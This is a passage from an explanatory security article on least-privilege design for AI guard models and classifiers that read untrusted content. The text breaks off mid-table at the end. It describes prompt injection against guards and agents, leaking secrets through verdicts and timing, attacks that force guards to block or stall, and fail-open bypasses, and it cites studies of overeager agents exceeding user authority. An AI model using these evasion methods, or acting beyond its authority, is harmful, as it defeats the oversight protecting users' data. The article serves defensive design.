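# Least-privilege design for AI guardrails and classifiers that read untrusted input

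## What a guard does and how it can misuse its permissions

A guard is a software component that inspects content, or an action another program proposes, and returns a judgement on it. Spam filters and virus scanners are long-standing examples. Newer guards check what people type into a chatbot and what it answers, as well as the web pages, files and emails that an AI agent (a language model that can operate software tools) reads as it works. Some guards are signature scanners, which match input against stored patterns such as hashes or byte strings. Others, called guard models, use a machine-learning model to make the judgement.

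A guard that inspects outside material reads untrusted content, meaning input that someone outside the system's trust boundary can write or alter. A hostile document may get past the guard, or it may give an attacker control of the guard and its permissions. Security engineers limit the damage from such a takeover with least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task requires. Applying this rule to a guard requires knowing what its task involves.

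### One emailed document, six stages

Someone outside a company emails an invoice to an employee, who asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's emails. Before the assistant reads the invoice, a tool-output classifier checks it. A tool-output classifier is any guard that inspects what a tool returned before an agent sees it. The check and its consequences have six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the stage needs |
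|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Copy the message from the mailbox | Read access to that message |
| Decode | Unpack the attachment and extract its text | Memory and processor time; no network, mailbox or passwords |
| Classify | Judge the text against a policy | The text, the policy, and the model or pattern database |
| Decide | Compare the verdict with the company's rules | The verdict and the rules, without the document |
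| Act | Release, quarantine or delete the message | Write access to that message |
| Log | Record the item, the verdict and the action | Permission to add entries, without reading or erasing old ones |

The verdict is the guard's output, such as allow, block or a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two freely downloadable guard models, says that the model outputs a conclusion and developers decide what, if anything, to do with it. The enforcer is the component that then carries out the verdict.

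A guard needs more permissions to act on content than to judge it. Cisco's *What access permissions does Secure Email Threat Defense request from Microsoft?* shows this for one commercial email scanner. In read mode, the product requests permission to read mail. It requests write permission only in the mode that also lets it create quarantine folders and move or delete messages. Microsoft also lets administrators restrict an application's mail permissions to a chosen group of mailboxes, which limits what the scanner can fetch.

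The risks of logging are easy to overlook. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including a model's full input and output. Such a log contains both private mail and hostile text, and any model that later reads it to write a report is exposed to the attacker's words.

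Commercial scanners often put these stages under one identity. Check Point's *Office 365 Mail* lists 22 permissions and two administrator roles that customers grant to Avanan, an email-security application, and gives a purpose for each. They include reading and writing mail in all mailboxes, sending mail as any user and managing all users' identities. For example, Avanan writes to mailboxes to quarantine messages after delivery, and one role lets it block any compromised account, even a top administrator's. Customers can withdraw two of the permissions after set-up and reduce that role. The list covers the whole application, so it doesn't show which internal process uses which permission, and the code that parses attachments may hold none of them. But the stages still share one application identity on Microsoft's side.

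Other vendors request similar access. Stoïk's *Required permissions* lists read and write access to every mailbox, for both scanning and remediation. Trustifi's *Microsoft Graph API Permissions* lists the same access, for moving spam and removing malicious messages. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with the minimum permissions for its own AI agent that triages suspected phishing.

### Why a guard model is open to prompt injection

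A developer writes instructions for a language model, and the software appends the material to process. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write this as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and || joins the two strings. An outsider who writes d can put instructions in it. Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that a model treats as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, where a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV may get it approved.

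Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data separate. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between commands and data. David C therefore thinks prompt injection will probably never have an equally complete fix.

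Newer guard models have the same weakness, because they read their instructions and the hostile text in one input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a policy along with the content to classify, which lets developers rewrite the policy without retraining the model. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples instead of reading a policy, so its input contains no instructions for hostile text to override, although an attacker may still find content that it misclassifies.

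Training a model to classify does not seem to make it more resistant to manipulation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a user message tries to extract a phrase that higher-ranking instructions forbid the model to give unless a secret condition holds. The larger guard model scored 0.728, where higher is better, against 0.780 for the general-purpose model it was built from. The smaller one scored 0.512, against 0.639 for its own base model. OpenAI ran this test in ordinary chat, a use it advises against for these guard models, so the scores do not measure how often a hostile document changes a guard's verdict.

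Marking the outside text as data offers limited protection. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, relayed research showing that models identify the source of text partly by its style. When the researchers rewrote text to look less like the model's usual format for a given role, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, though the meaning was the same to a human reader. The general-purpose model behind OpenAI's smaller guard was among those susceptible to confusing one source with another.

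Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition content that only misleads a model with false statements. The distinction makes little practical difference for a guard that can only answer allow or block, because it gives the wrong answer whether it is deceived or hijacked. It matters once the guard can do anything else, because an attacker can then use injected instructions to try to make the guard misuse its other permissions.

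### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted by Levchenko (2017) in *Principles*, for a computer security course. The main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle also helps auditors, because fewer programs could be responsible if someone misuses a privilege.

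Under fail-safe defaults, another of the eight principles, permissions should list the actions a guard may take, and the system should refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, which people notice, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through, which they may not notice.

AI agents mostly don't follow these principles. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. The difficulty is partly technical, because a language model can perform many different functions and no one knows in advance which permissions it will need. A guard is easier to restrict because its job is narrow and a designer can list the permissions it needs before it runs.

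Even a program with few permissions can misuse them, because it may need a permission for one purpose and then use it for another. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard account of this problem. The story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, the staff gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which covered every file in SYSX, including the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL.

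One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler then requested write access to that file. The operating system opened it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The permission check worked as designed. It tested whether the compiler could write to SYSX, and the compiler could. The user had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler had both the user's authority, which it received when the user ran it, and its own license. It needed the license for statistics and should have used only the user's authority for debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one applied.

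Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access there, and programmers wrote the code before the directory had that name. It could refuse to write to any file with the billing file's name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to add each new one to a list of forbidden names. Tymshare did add a way for a program to choose which of its two authorities to use. That would have stopped this attack, but some applications turned out to need more than two.

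Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a ticket for it. Hardy had a stake in this answer because he went on to work on KeyKOS, an operating system built from capabilities, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on this remedy.

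The roles carry over to a guard that checks email:

| Role | At Tymshare | In an email guard |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The guard |
| Less privileged party | The user | The outside sender |
| Deputy's own authority | The home files license | Write access to every mailbox |
| Reason for that authority | Saving statistics | Quarantining harmful mail |
| What the party supplies | A file name | The text of a document |
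| Check that passes | The compiler holds the license | The guard's credential is valid |
| Possible harm | Loss of the billing records | Deletion or disclosure of other people's mail |

According to Hardy, the code that wrote debugging output was correct until the staff added the license. Similarly, a scanner that only reads mail may be reasonably safe until its vendor adds automatic deletion, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

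*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the same story to AI coding agents. Here the deputy serves both the person who installed the agent and whatever outside document or tool description the agent last retrieved. The comparison is limited because the compiler did exactly what its code specified and the user could influence it through only one field, meant for a file name, while any sentence in an email might influence a guard model. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of counting on a cure. Hardy's remedy still helps with impact. A classifier that receives only a read-only ticket to one message cannot open another mailbox, whatever the message contains.

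### Splitting the program: OpenSSH

Privilege separation divides a program so that the part exposed to hostile input has few permissions and a small trusted part has the rest. (Saltzer and Schroeder's "separation of privilege" is a different principle, which requires two keys to open one lock.) Provos, Friedl and Honeyman applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003). The OpenSSH server needs superuser rights because it uses the machine's private key and starts sessions for different users. It also parses data from anyone who connects. When one process did both jobs, a bug in the parsing could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

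Provos and colleagues split that process in two. A privileged parent, the monitor, creates a child process, which gives up its privileges. The child runs under an otherwise unused user ID, with an empty directory in place of the file system, and handles all the network traffic. When it needs something privileged, it sends the monitor a request from a short fixed list. The monitor checks whether the request is valid at that point in the login and shuts down if it isn't. At the start, the only valid requests are for the key exchange parameters and for a signature.

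The interface also limits what the monitor returns to the child. The child submits a value and gets back a signature, but never receives the private key. When it submits a password, it learns only whether the login succeeded. After login, if the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes the child a file descriptor, the closest Unix equivalent of one of Hardy's tickets.

Splitting OpenSSH by privilege altered only about 950 of its 44,000 lines of code and added roughly 3,000, and a login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. Two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, now ran without privileges. Provos and colleagues examined five known flaws and found that the split would have kept each from giving an attacker superuser rights. One of the flaws was in code meant to detect an attack on the SSH protocol, so a guard had itself given attackers a way in. Another was in zlib,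 an outside decompression library, so auditing OpenSSH's own source could not have found it. A guard's decode stage depends on such libraries, and antivirus products have had many flaws in theirs. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

An attacker who controlled the child could still open local network connections or use up the machine's resources, so egress (outbound network access) needed a separate limit. The attacker could also target the monitor's interface, so Provos and colleagues kept it small.

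The natural way to split a guard is to have the child decode and classify the document, then pass a verdict to the monitor, which acts on it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI agents. A low-privilege part reads documents and may propose actions, and a high-privilege part checks them before carrying them out. The boundary depends on that check and does not require the model to notice an attack. However, a guard lacks one strength of the OpenSSH design, whose monitor verifies the password itself so that a hijacked child cannot fake a login. A guard's monitor can check that a verdict has the right form, but to check that it is correct, the monitor would have to examine the document, which the split is meant to prevent.

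### What a designer can restrict, and where designers disagree

A designer can limit a guard in four respects.

- What it reads. A classifier might receive one attachment, a whole conversation or every mailbox. It cannot leak mail that it never received.
- What it returns. A label from a fixed list leaves an attacker little room. An explanation in free text can carry the attacker's words to the next model that reads it, and gpt-oss-safeguard does return its reasoning along with its conclusion. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a proposal to pair a model that has tools with one that reads untrusted text, lets fixed categories pass between the two because software can validate them.
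- What it can call. PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities* describes AI scanners that test web applications from inside a company's network, often with logged-in accounts. An attacker who steers one can reach internal services that are closed to the public.
- What it can change. The same scanners may be able to delete users or alter account settings. An email guard may be able to delete messages, send them or block accounts.

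These permissions are more dangerous in combination. A guard has little opportunity to leak private data, such as mail, unless it has both access to that data and egress. Willison therefore sets stricter rules for any model that mixes untrusted content with private data. It may call only services that can be trusted not to leak the data, and it may not produce outbound links or images.

Designers disagree about which of the four to restrict. Some focus on what the guard returns, but they differ on how strictly to limit it. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes strict designs in which the part that reads untrusted content returns a sealed value. The privileged model cannot see this value, so it cannot act on anything the document reveals. Jacob and colleagues accept some risk by letting numbers, true-or-false values and fixed choices through.

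Others prefer to restrict what the guard reads, and have it judge proposed actions without seeing the untrusted content. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gives one reason to monitor actions: an action can be dangerous even when every input was trustworthy, so an input filter would miss it. A third group accepts that a useful guard needs tools, and limits what it can call and change. PortSwigger takes this approach, with dedicated test accounts and access controls that hold even if an attacker controls the model's reasoning.

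Another question is whether a model should hold any authority. David C favours fixed, non-model safeguards on what a system can do, and endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under that rule, a guard model reading a stranger's invoice would have no rights over the company's mailboxes, because the stranger has none. Something still has to move the invoice to quarantine, and designers have not agreed on how much control a model should have over that step.

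## The case for a guard that can only return a verdict

Some designers think a guard model may read anything, however hostile, as long as an attacker who takes it over gains only the choice of verdict. Their guard has no tools, secrets, memory or outbound network access, and it returns one value from a fixed list, such as allow or block. Ordinary software checks that the value is on the list before acting on it.

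The guard keeps no memory between documents, so an instruction in one email cannot change its verdict on the next.

The guard must lack tools and egress before it begins to read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare AI agents that give up the ability to send messages at different moments. An agent that gave it up only after reading an email could still send out private data already in its memory. Giving it up before reading anything untrusted made the agent secure however the model behaved, provided each injected instruction triggered a single tool call.

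### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison's dual-LLM pattern for personal assistants is an early version of this idea. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison assumes it could turn hostile at any moment. A controller, an ordinary program, passes material between them and carries out the privileged model's actions.

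Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and assigns it the name $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1.
5. The controller inserts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
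6. The privileged model asks to display $VAR2, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

The privileged model refers to the email and the summary by name, without reading either. An instruction hidden in the email reaches only a model that has no tools.

Willison still called this solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complex, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it. The user also reads the summary, so a hijacked quarantined model can be used to trick the user, for example into pasting private data into a website. In 2025 Willison added that CaMeL, a later design from Google DeepMind, addresses a flaw in the pattern. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of AI agents and information flow, criticises agent designs with a fixed two-model split as too rigid.

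Most of these drawbacks matter less for a guard. It has one job, so it needs little flexibility, and it doesn't have to show anyone a summary. It only needs to return a category from a fixed list, which is the one kind of output that Willison lets the privileged model read.

### Letting numbers and fixed choices through

A sealed variable does not help a model that has to decide something from its contents. An assistant cannot agree on a meeting time if it may not learn which times the other person suggested. Jacob and colleagues address this with type-directed privilege separation, which lets the quarantined model send the privileged one four types of value:

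- an integer
- a floating-point number, which can have a fractional part
- a boolean, meaning true or false
- an enum, meaning one choice from a list of strings that the developer vetted in advance.

Jacob and colleagues don't let the quarantined model return free text, because free text can contain an instruction, which a single number or a vetted choice cannot. The model may return several values at once, but the developer caps the length of any list because a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence, one number per letter, and the privileged model might decode it. They enforce the format with structured outputs, a feature that makes a model's answer fit a given template.

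They tried this on three agents that need to use untrusted content.

The shopping agent reads product reviews, and a hostile review tries to stop it from buying the product the user wants. In the defended version, the quarantined model gives each review two integer scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

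The calendar agent arranges meetings by email, and a hostile correspondent tries to get private details from the user's calendar. The quarantined model returns a list of suggested times chosen from a fixed set of slots. The meeting's description is passed on only as a sealed variable.

A hostile bug report tells the bug-fixing agent to create an unrelated file. In this design, the quarantined model returns the type of bug, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious places in the code. It can't return file names, because they are text, so the system numbers every file beforehand and the model returns the number. A planner that has not seen the report then writes three possible plans. A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. Of the components in the three designs, this judge is the most like a guard, because it reads hostile text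 and can return only one of three values.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence caused no measurable loss in two cases, but in the other it reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute that loss to the bug reports, whose explanations in ordinary language are important for fixing the bugs.

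The zeros are limited evidence because each case study used one fixed injection text, and the attacks aimed to give the agent a new instruction. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent an attacker from making the quarantined model return misleading values, such as the wrong file number. The medians give the shopping agent some protection, because one hostile review among many can shift a median only slightly. A guard that judges a single email lacks this protection because it has no other readings to combine.

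*Twin Agent*, from an overlapping group of researchers, relaxes the ban on free text because fixed types often leave the privileged model with too little information. The quarantined side may send short written hints. Software truncates or blocks any hint over a length limit, and an injection detector screens every hint. The design relies on the assumption that short injections rarely work against the strongest models. That may be a reasonable bet for an agent that fixes software, which works much worse without context, but it is a poor bet for a guard, which can do its job without sending any text. An integer also poses no injection risk whichever model reads it, unlike a hint, whose safety depends on the model.

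### How many bits a verdict can carry

A verdict with k possible values carries at most log₂(k) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, Heusser and Malacaria (2010) used the same limit to measure how much confidential data could leak through flaws in the Linux operating system.

| What the guard returns | Possible values | Most it can carry |
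|---|---|---|
| Allow or block | 2 | 1 bit |
| Allow, block or unsure | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One of three labels, with a whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 3 × 101 = 303 | 8.2 bits |
| An explanation of 200 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000²⁰⁰ | about 3,300 bits |

The last figure is 200 × log₂(100,000), or 200 × 16.6. At eight bits per character, 3,300 bits can encode about 400 characters, enough for a password or a detailed set of instructions.

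*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this reasoning in FIDES, a system that labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. FIDES also ranks data types by how much information they can carry, from booleans to enums to free text, which has no limit. A developer can then write a rule that accepts a boolean derived from untrusted content but refuses a string from the same source.

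Many guard models write an explanation along with the verdict. Passing the explanation to the agent can help it look for the information elsewhere when the guard blocks a web page, but it also gives instructions injected into the page another way to reach the agent. The agent may be more likely to follow those instructions when they come from a security component.

A list of reason codes keeps most of the benefit. A guard that can return either allow or block with one of 30 reasons has 31 possible outputs, so each output can carry about 5 bits. The developer writes one fixed sentence for each code, and the agent sees that sentence. The full explanation can go to a log for a person to read, as long as no model with tools reads it later.

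### How a guard can leak a secret through its verdicts

The capacity limit applies to each verdict, so an attacker who can observe many verdicts can collect many bits. Suppose a company gives its email guard a confidential code so that the guard can stop staff from sending it out. The same guard also reads incoming mail. An outsider who hijacks the guard can make its verdict depend on part of the code, then watch whether the email bounces or the assistant replies. The outsider can learn the rest by sending more emails.

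An ordinary password check also answers yes or no, but it is much safer. Heusser and Malacaria calculate that a guess at a random 64-bit password reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the guess is almost certainly wrong and rules out only one possibility. A yes-or-no answer reveals a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. A password check only tests whether a guess is correct, whereas a hijacked guard model may answer any question the attacker chooses, including one that splits the remaining possibilities in half.

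Telling a model to protect a secret is not reliable. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) placed a random 16-character code in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then talked 296 of them into disclosing the code. One disclosure was enough to count, and the models could answer in free text, so this is not an estimate of how often a verdict-only guard would leak. However, the researchers also found that one model behaved in a way that could let an attacker test guesses by watching whether it refuses.

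A code of that length, made of letters and digits, contains about 95 bits. A hijacked guard would need at least 96 yes-or-no verdicts to reveal it completely. If the attacker could also see the three labels and the score, 12 verdicts might be enough.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found the same relationship in attacks on seven language models. If each query leaks I bits about whether an attack is working, and the attacker accepts a failure probability of ε, the attack needs at least log₂(1/ε) / I queries. In their experiments, attackers who saw only the model's answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw its numerical scores for possible next tokens needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full written reasoning needed a few dozen. The attacks included extracting system prompts and getting past safety training. None targeted a guard with a fixed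 list of verdicts, but the result suggests keeping a guard's scores and reasons away from outsiders. An attacker who can see a score can also use it to revise a harmful document little by little until it passes.

Verdicts may leak more than the calculation suggests, because log₂(k) counts only the values the designer listed. In Dongol's example, a user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injected instruction tries to send private data instead. The monitor allows the injected message only if the private data matches the approved reply. The attacker receives the same single message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if there is a match, so an attacker who can time it learns whether the data matched. FIDES does not protect against timing leaks either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists error behaviour and the number of times a program repeats an action as further ways to leak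 data.

The best protection is to give the guard nothing secret. Jacob and colleagues let any information flow to the quarantined model, reasoning that it cannot choose actions. This protects against hijacked actions but protects secrets less well. As Dongol points out, an injection in the dual-LLM pattern can only corrupt an answer, but the corrupted answer can depend on everything in the query. A guard that judges a stranger's email should therefore receive only the email and the policy, and the company should assume that outsiders can eventually learn the policy.

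A guard without private context can miss some attacks. A request to change a supplier's bank details may look harmless unless the guard can compare them with the existing ones. Ordinary software can sometimes make that comparison after a guard model has extracted the new account number. If the guard does need private context, the designer can limit how many verdicts any one outsider can observe.

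### The verdict is itself a power

The main objection to this design is that the amount of information a guard can return does not measure the harm it can cause. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* suggests that a policy may let a boolean from an untrusted source influence a consequential action, since the source contributes only 1 bit. That limit stops the source from passing on smuggled instructions, but if a payment depends on a yes-or-no answer, an attacker who controls the answer can still release the payment.

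An attacker who forces the guard to answer "allow" removes its protection for that document. If the system's other controls still apply, the system is about as safe as it would be without a guard. It is less safe if the company relaxed those controls because it had a guard, or if the verdict grants permission for an action. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Shield to Target* that commercial coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, use guard models to approve actions automatically. In these agents, a forced "allow" replaces a person's consent. Serpa and colleagues advise developers not to let a model be the sole judge of anything consequential.

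The argument for a verdict-only guard applies better when the verdict can only take permissions away. A "block" verdict then withholds a document or an action, and an "allow" verdict leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

An attacker can also force the guard to answer "block", which denies people the use of the system. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) published an early study of this attack on language models, *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. They assumed that an attacker could insert short text into another person's requests, for example by compromising that person's software. With full access to the guard model's internals, they found insertions of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, block over 97% of harmless requests. Without that access, their insertions still got between 51% and 87% blocked, depending on where the text appeared. The same approach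 caused GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to block less than 16% of requests.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two defences, which made the attack less effective but left the guard nearly useless, raising its miss rate above 70% and its false-positive rate above 10%. These models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. But the experiment showed that an attacker can cause false positives on purpose, so the average false-positive rate on ordinary documents is a poor measure of this risk.

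The harm from a forced block depends on whose content is blocked. An attacker who gets their own email blocked gains nothing, because not sending it would have had the same result. The attack becomes useful when one verdict covers both the attacker's text and someone else's. A hostile review could keep an agent from reading a whole shop page, and one reply could do the same for a long email thread.

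A designer can reduce this by having the guard judge smaller pieces separately, as Jacob and colleagues do with reviews. Blocking one review then leaves the rest of the page in place. But a guard that sees only one piece at a time may miss an attack spread over several.

### Failing open and failing closed

A guard can also crash, run out of time or return something that is not on the list. A system that fails open lets the item through in these cases, and one that fails closed blocks it. An attacker who can make the guard fail can force that outcome, so the choice between them affects security, although engineers often treat it as a question about reliability.

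Zhou and colleagues wrote text that made guard models reason for far longer than usual. Across several models, a check used 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal. In one multi-agent system, a single check took more than 12 minutes. When several agents shared one guard, harmless work waited around two minutes behind the poisoned item. This later attack exploited the same reasoning that Zhang and colleagues had suggested might protect a model against forced blocking.

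A time limit caps the delay, but the system must then either allow or block any action whose check is unfinished. Zhou and colleagues compared both policies on ten online shopping tasks, with a guard that reviewed each action and a 30-second limit. Without an attack, the agent completed five of the ten tasks.

| | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when time runs out | The action goes ahead unreviewed | The system blocks the action |
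| Tasks completed under attack | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Checks that timed out | 17 | 34 |
| What the attacker gains | A way past the guard | Denial of service |

Under the fail-open policy, the agent filled in payment details and submitted an order even though 10 of the 11 checks on that task had timed out. Under the fail-closed policy, the system blocked 34 of 55 actions. Ten tasks are too few to tell whether failing open allowed more work than running without an attack, but the difference in what went unreviewed is clear.

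Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under any fixed policy. They are right that failing open and failing closed both do some damage, but the damage is not equal, and a system can apply different policies to different actions. Failing closed makes sense for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, where a mistake may be permanent and a delay is usually temporary. Failing open is easier to defend when the action is reversible and another control also covers it, or when blocking it could be dangerous, as with an urgent message to a hospital.

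There are also options between the two. An email system can hold a message and check it again later. An agent can read a document that the guard failed to check if the system first removes the agent's ability to send messages or change anything. Dongol's proofs support applying the restriction before the agent reads the document. The agent can then no longer send a reply.

Returning only a verdict makes such failures less likely, because a guard that writes one label has less opportunity to produce long output. Zhou and colleagues tested a guard model trained to give brief answers and found that it resisted text designed to prolong its output. They slowed it down only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, which an outsider who only writes a document cannot do. Returning only a verdict may make the guard less accurate, however, since written reasoning helps a guard model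 judge actions whose danger depends on context. Giving each document its own time limit and each source its own queue would let a guard reason at some length without letting one sender delay everyone else.

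## The case for approving actions without reading untrusted content

Some designers keep untrusted documents away from the guard. When an AI agent proposes an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the guard compares the action with what the user asked for. A hidden instruction in a web page may still mislead the agent, but the guard never reads the page.

A guard can block many harmful actions without reading untrusted content because those actions look wrong whatever caused them. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent tries to upload a password file, the guard can block the upload without reading the instruction on the page that prompted it. However, the guard has less information than the agent about why an action makes sense, so it may block useful work or approve an action it can't properly assess.

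### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can click, type and move between websites on the user's behalf. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google protects it. A planning model reads web pages and chooses the next action, so a hostile page or product review can mislead it. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the action serves the user's goal.

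The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not raw web content, and can approve or veto the action. After a veto, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can try something else. If the planner fails repeatedly, it can return control to the user. The design draws on the dual-LLM pattern and on CaMeL, in which fixed rules control what an agent may do.

Parker writes that the web cannot poison the Critic "directly", but an indirect route remains. The planner chooses its action after reading the page, so an attacker who controls the planner also controls part of what the Critic reads. The risk depends on what the metadata contains, and Parker does not list its fields. The full text of an outgoing message would give an attacker far more room for a persuasive argument than a website's address and a type of action.

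Google also limits which websites the agent can use. Browsers identify a site by its origin, which combines its domain with some technical details of the connection, and they normally stop one origin from reading another's data. An agent that works across several sites could carry data past that barrier. Chrome's design therefore gives each task two sets of origins:

- Read-only origins, whose content the agent may read.
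- Read-writable origins, where it may also click and type.

When the planner proposes a new origin, a gating function that doesn't see web content decides whether the site is relevant to the task. Chrome can keep the agent from seeing content from unapproved origins, including advertisements embedded in a page it is allowed to read. A hijacked planner could then leak data only from sites it can read and only to sites it can write to.

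The origin sets add a limit that doesn't depend on the Critic judging every action correctly, because the browser can enforce them however persuasive the planner's output is. The gating function can still admit the wrong site, since it uses a variant of the Critic to decide whether the planner may visit a new origin. When the model writes a web address itself, a fixed rule also allows only known public addresses, because an invented one could carry private data to the site's owner.

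By December 2025, Google had shipped a first version of the origin design that tracked the read-writable set but not the read-only one. In the August post *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) described the Critic as part of auto browse, Chrome's feature for automated tasks, and wrote that Google was extending site isolation to limit agents to relevant origins. Neither post gives error rates for the Critic, so they don't show how well it works.

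Chrome uses other safeguards alongside the Critic. The agent is meant to ask the user before it makes a purchase or sends a message, and a separate classifier checks every page the agent sees for prompt injection. That classifier reads untrusted content, but it can only stop actions, not approve them.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code can run commands on its user's computer, and it originally asked for permission before running most of them. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (24 March 2026) introduced a mode in which guard models make these decisions instead.

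Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two guards that read different material. One, a tool-output classifier that Anthropic calls a probe, adds a warning to the agent's input if a file, web page or command output looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. It cannot remove the content or approve an action, so an attacker who controls the probe can only suppress a warning or cause a false one.

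The other guard, the transcript classifier, judges actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent sends to its tools. Software first removes the tool outputs, because hostile text usually enters through them, and the agent's prose, in case the agent argues for something unsafe.

Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation". The classifier can block the command without seeing the file, because the command would send out passwords and the user never asked for that.

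Many actions never reach the classifier. Fixed rules allow file reads and searches, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project usually go to the classifier. Users can write their own rules to allow particular commands, but auto mode suspends the broadest of these, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they could let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

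The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same input again in the second stage and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second rarely runs.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer approach. In the original design, 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total stopped the agent and brought in the user. If no user was available, the program ended.

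Anthropic has since changed two of these details. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an unattended session now continues after reaching a limit, although the blocked action still doesn't run. This keeps long jobs going, but it also lets a hijacked agent keep trying variations. In most sessions, the agent now receives the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written reason. A hijacked agent learns less from this, but an agent that made an innocent mistake also has more trouble finding an acceptable alternative.

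### What the two stages get wrong

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out.

| | False positives, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
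| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
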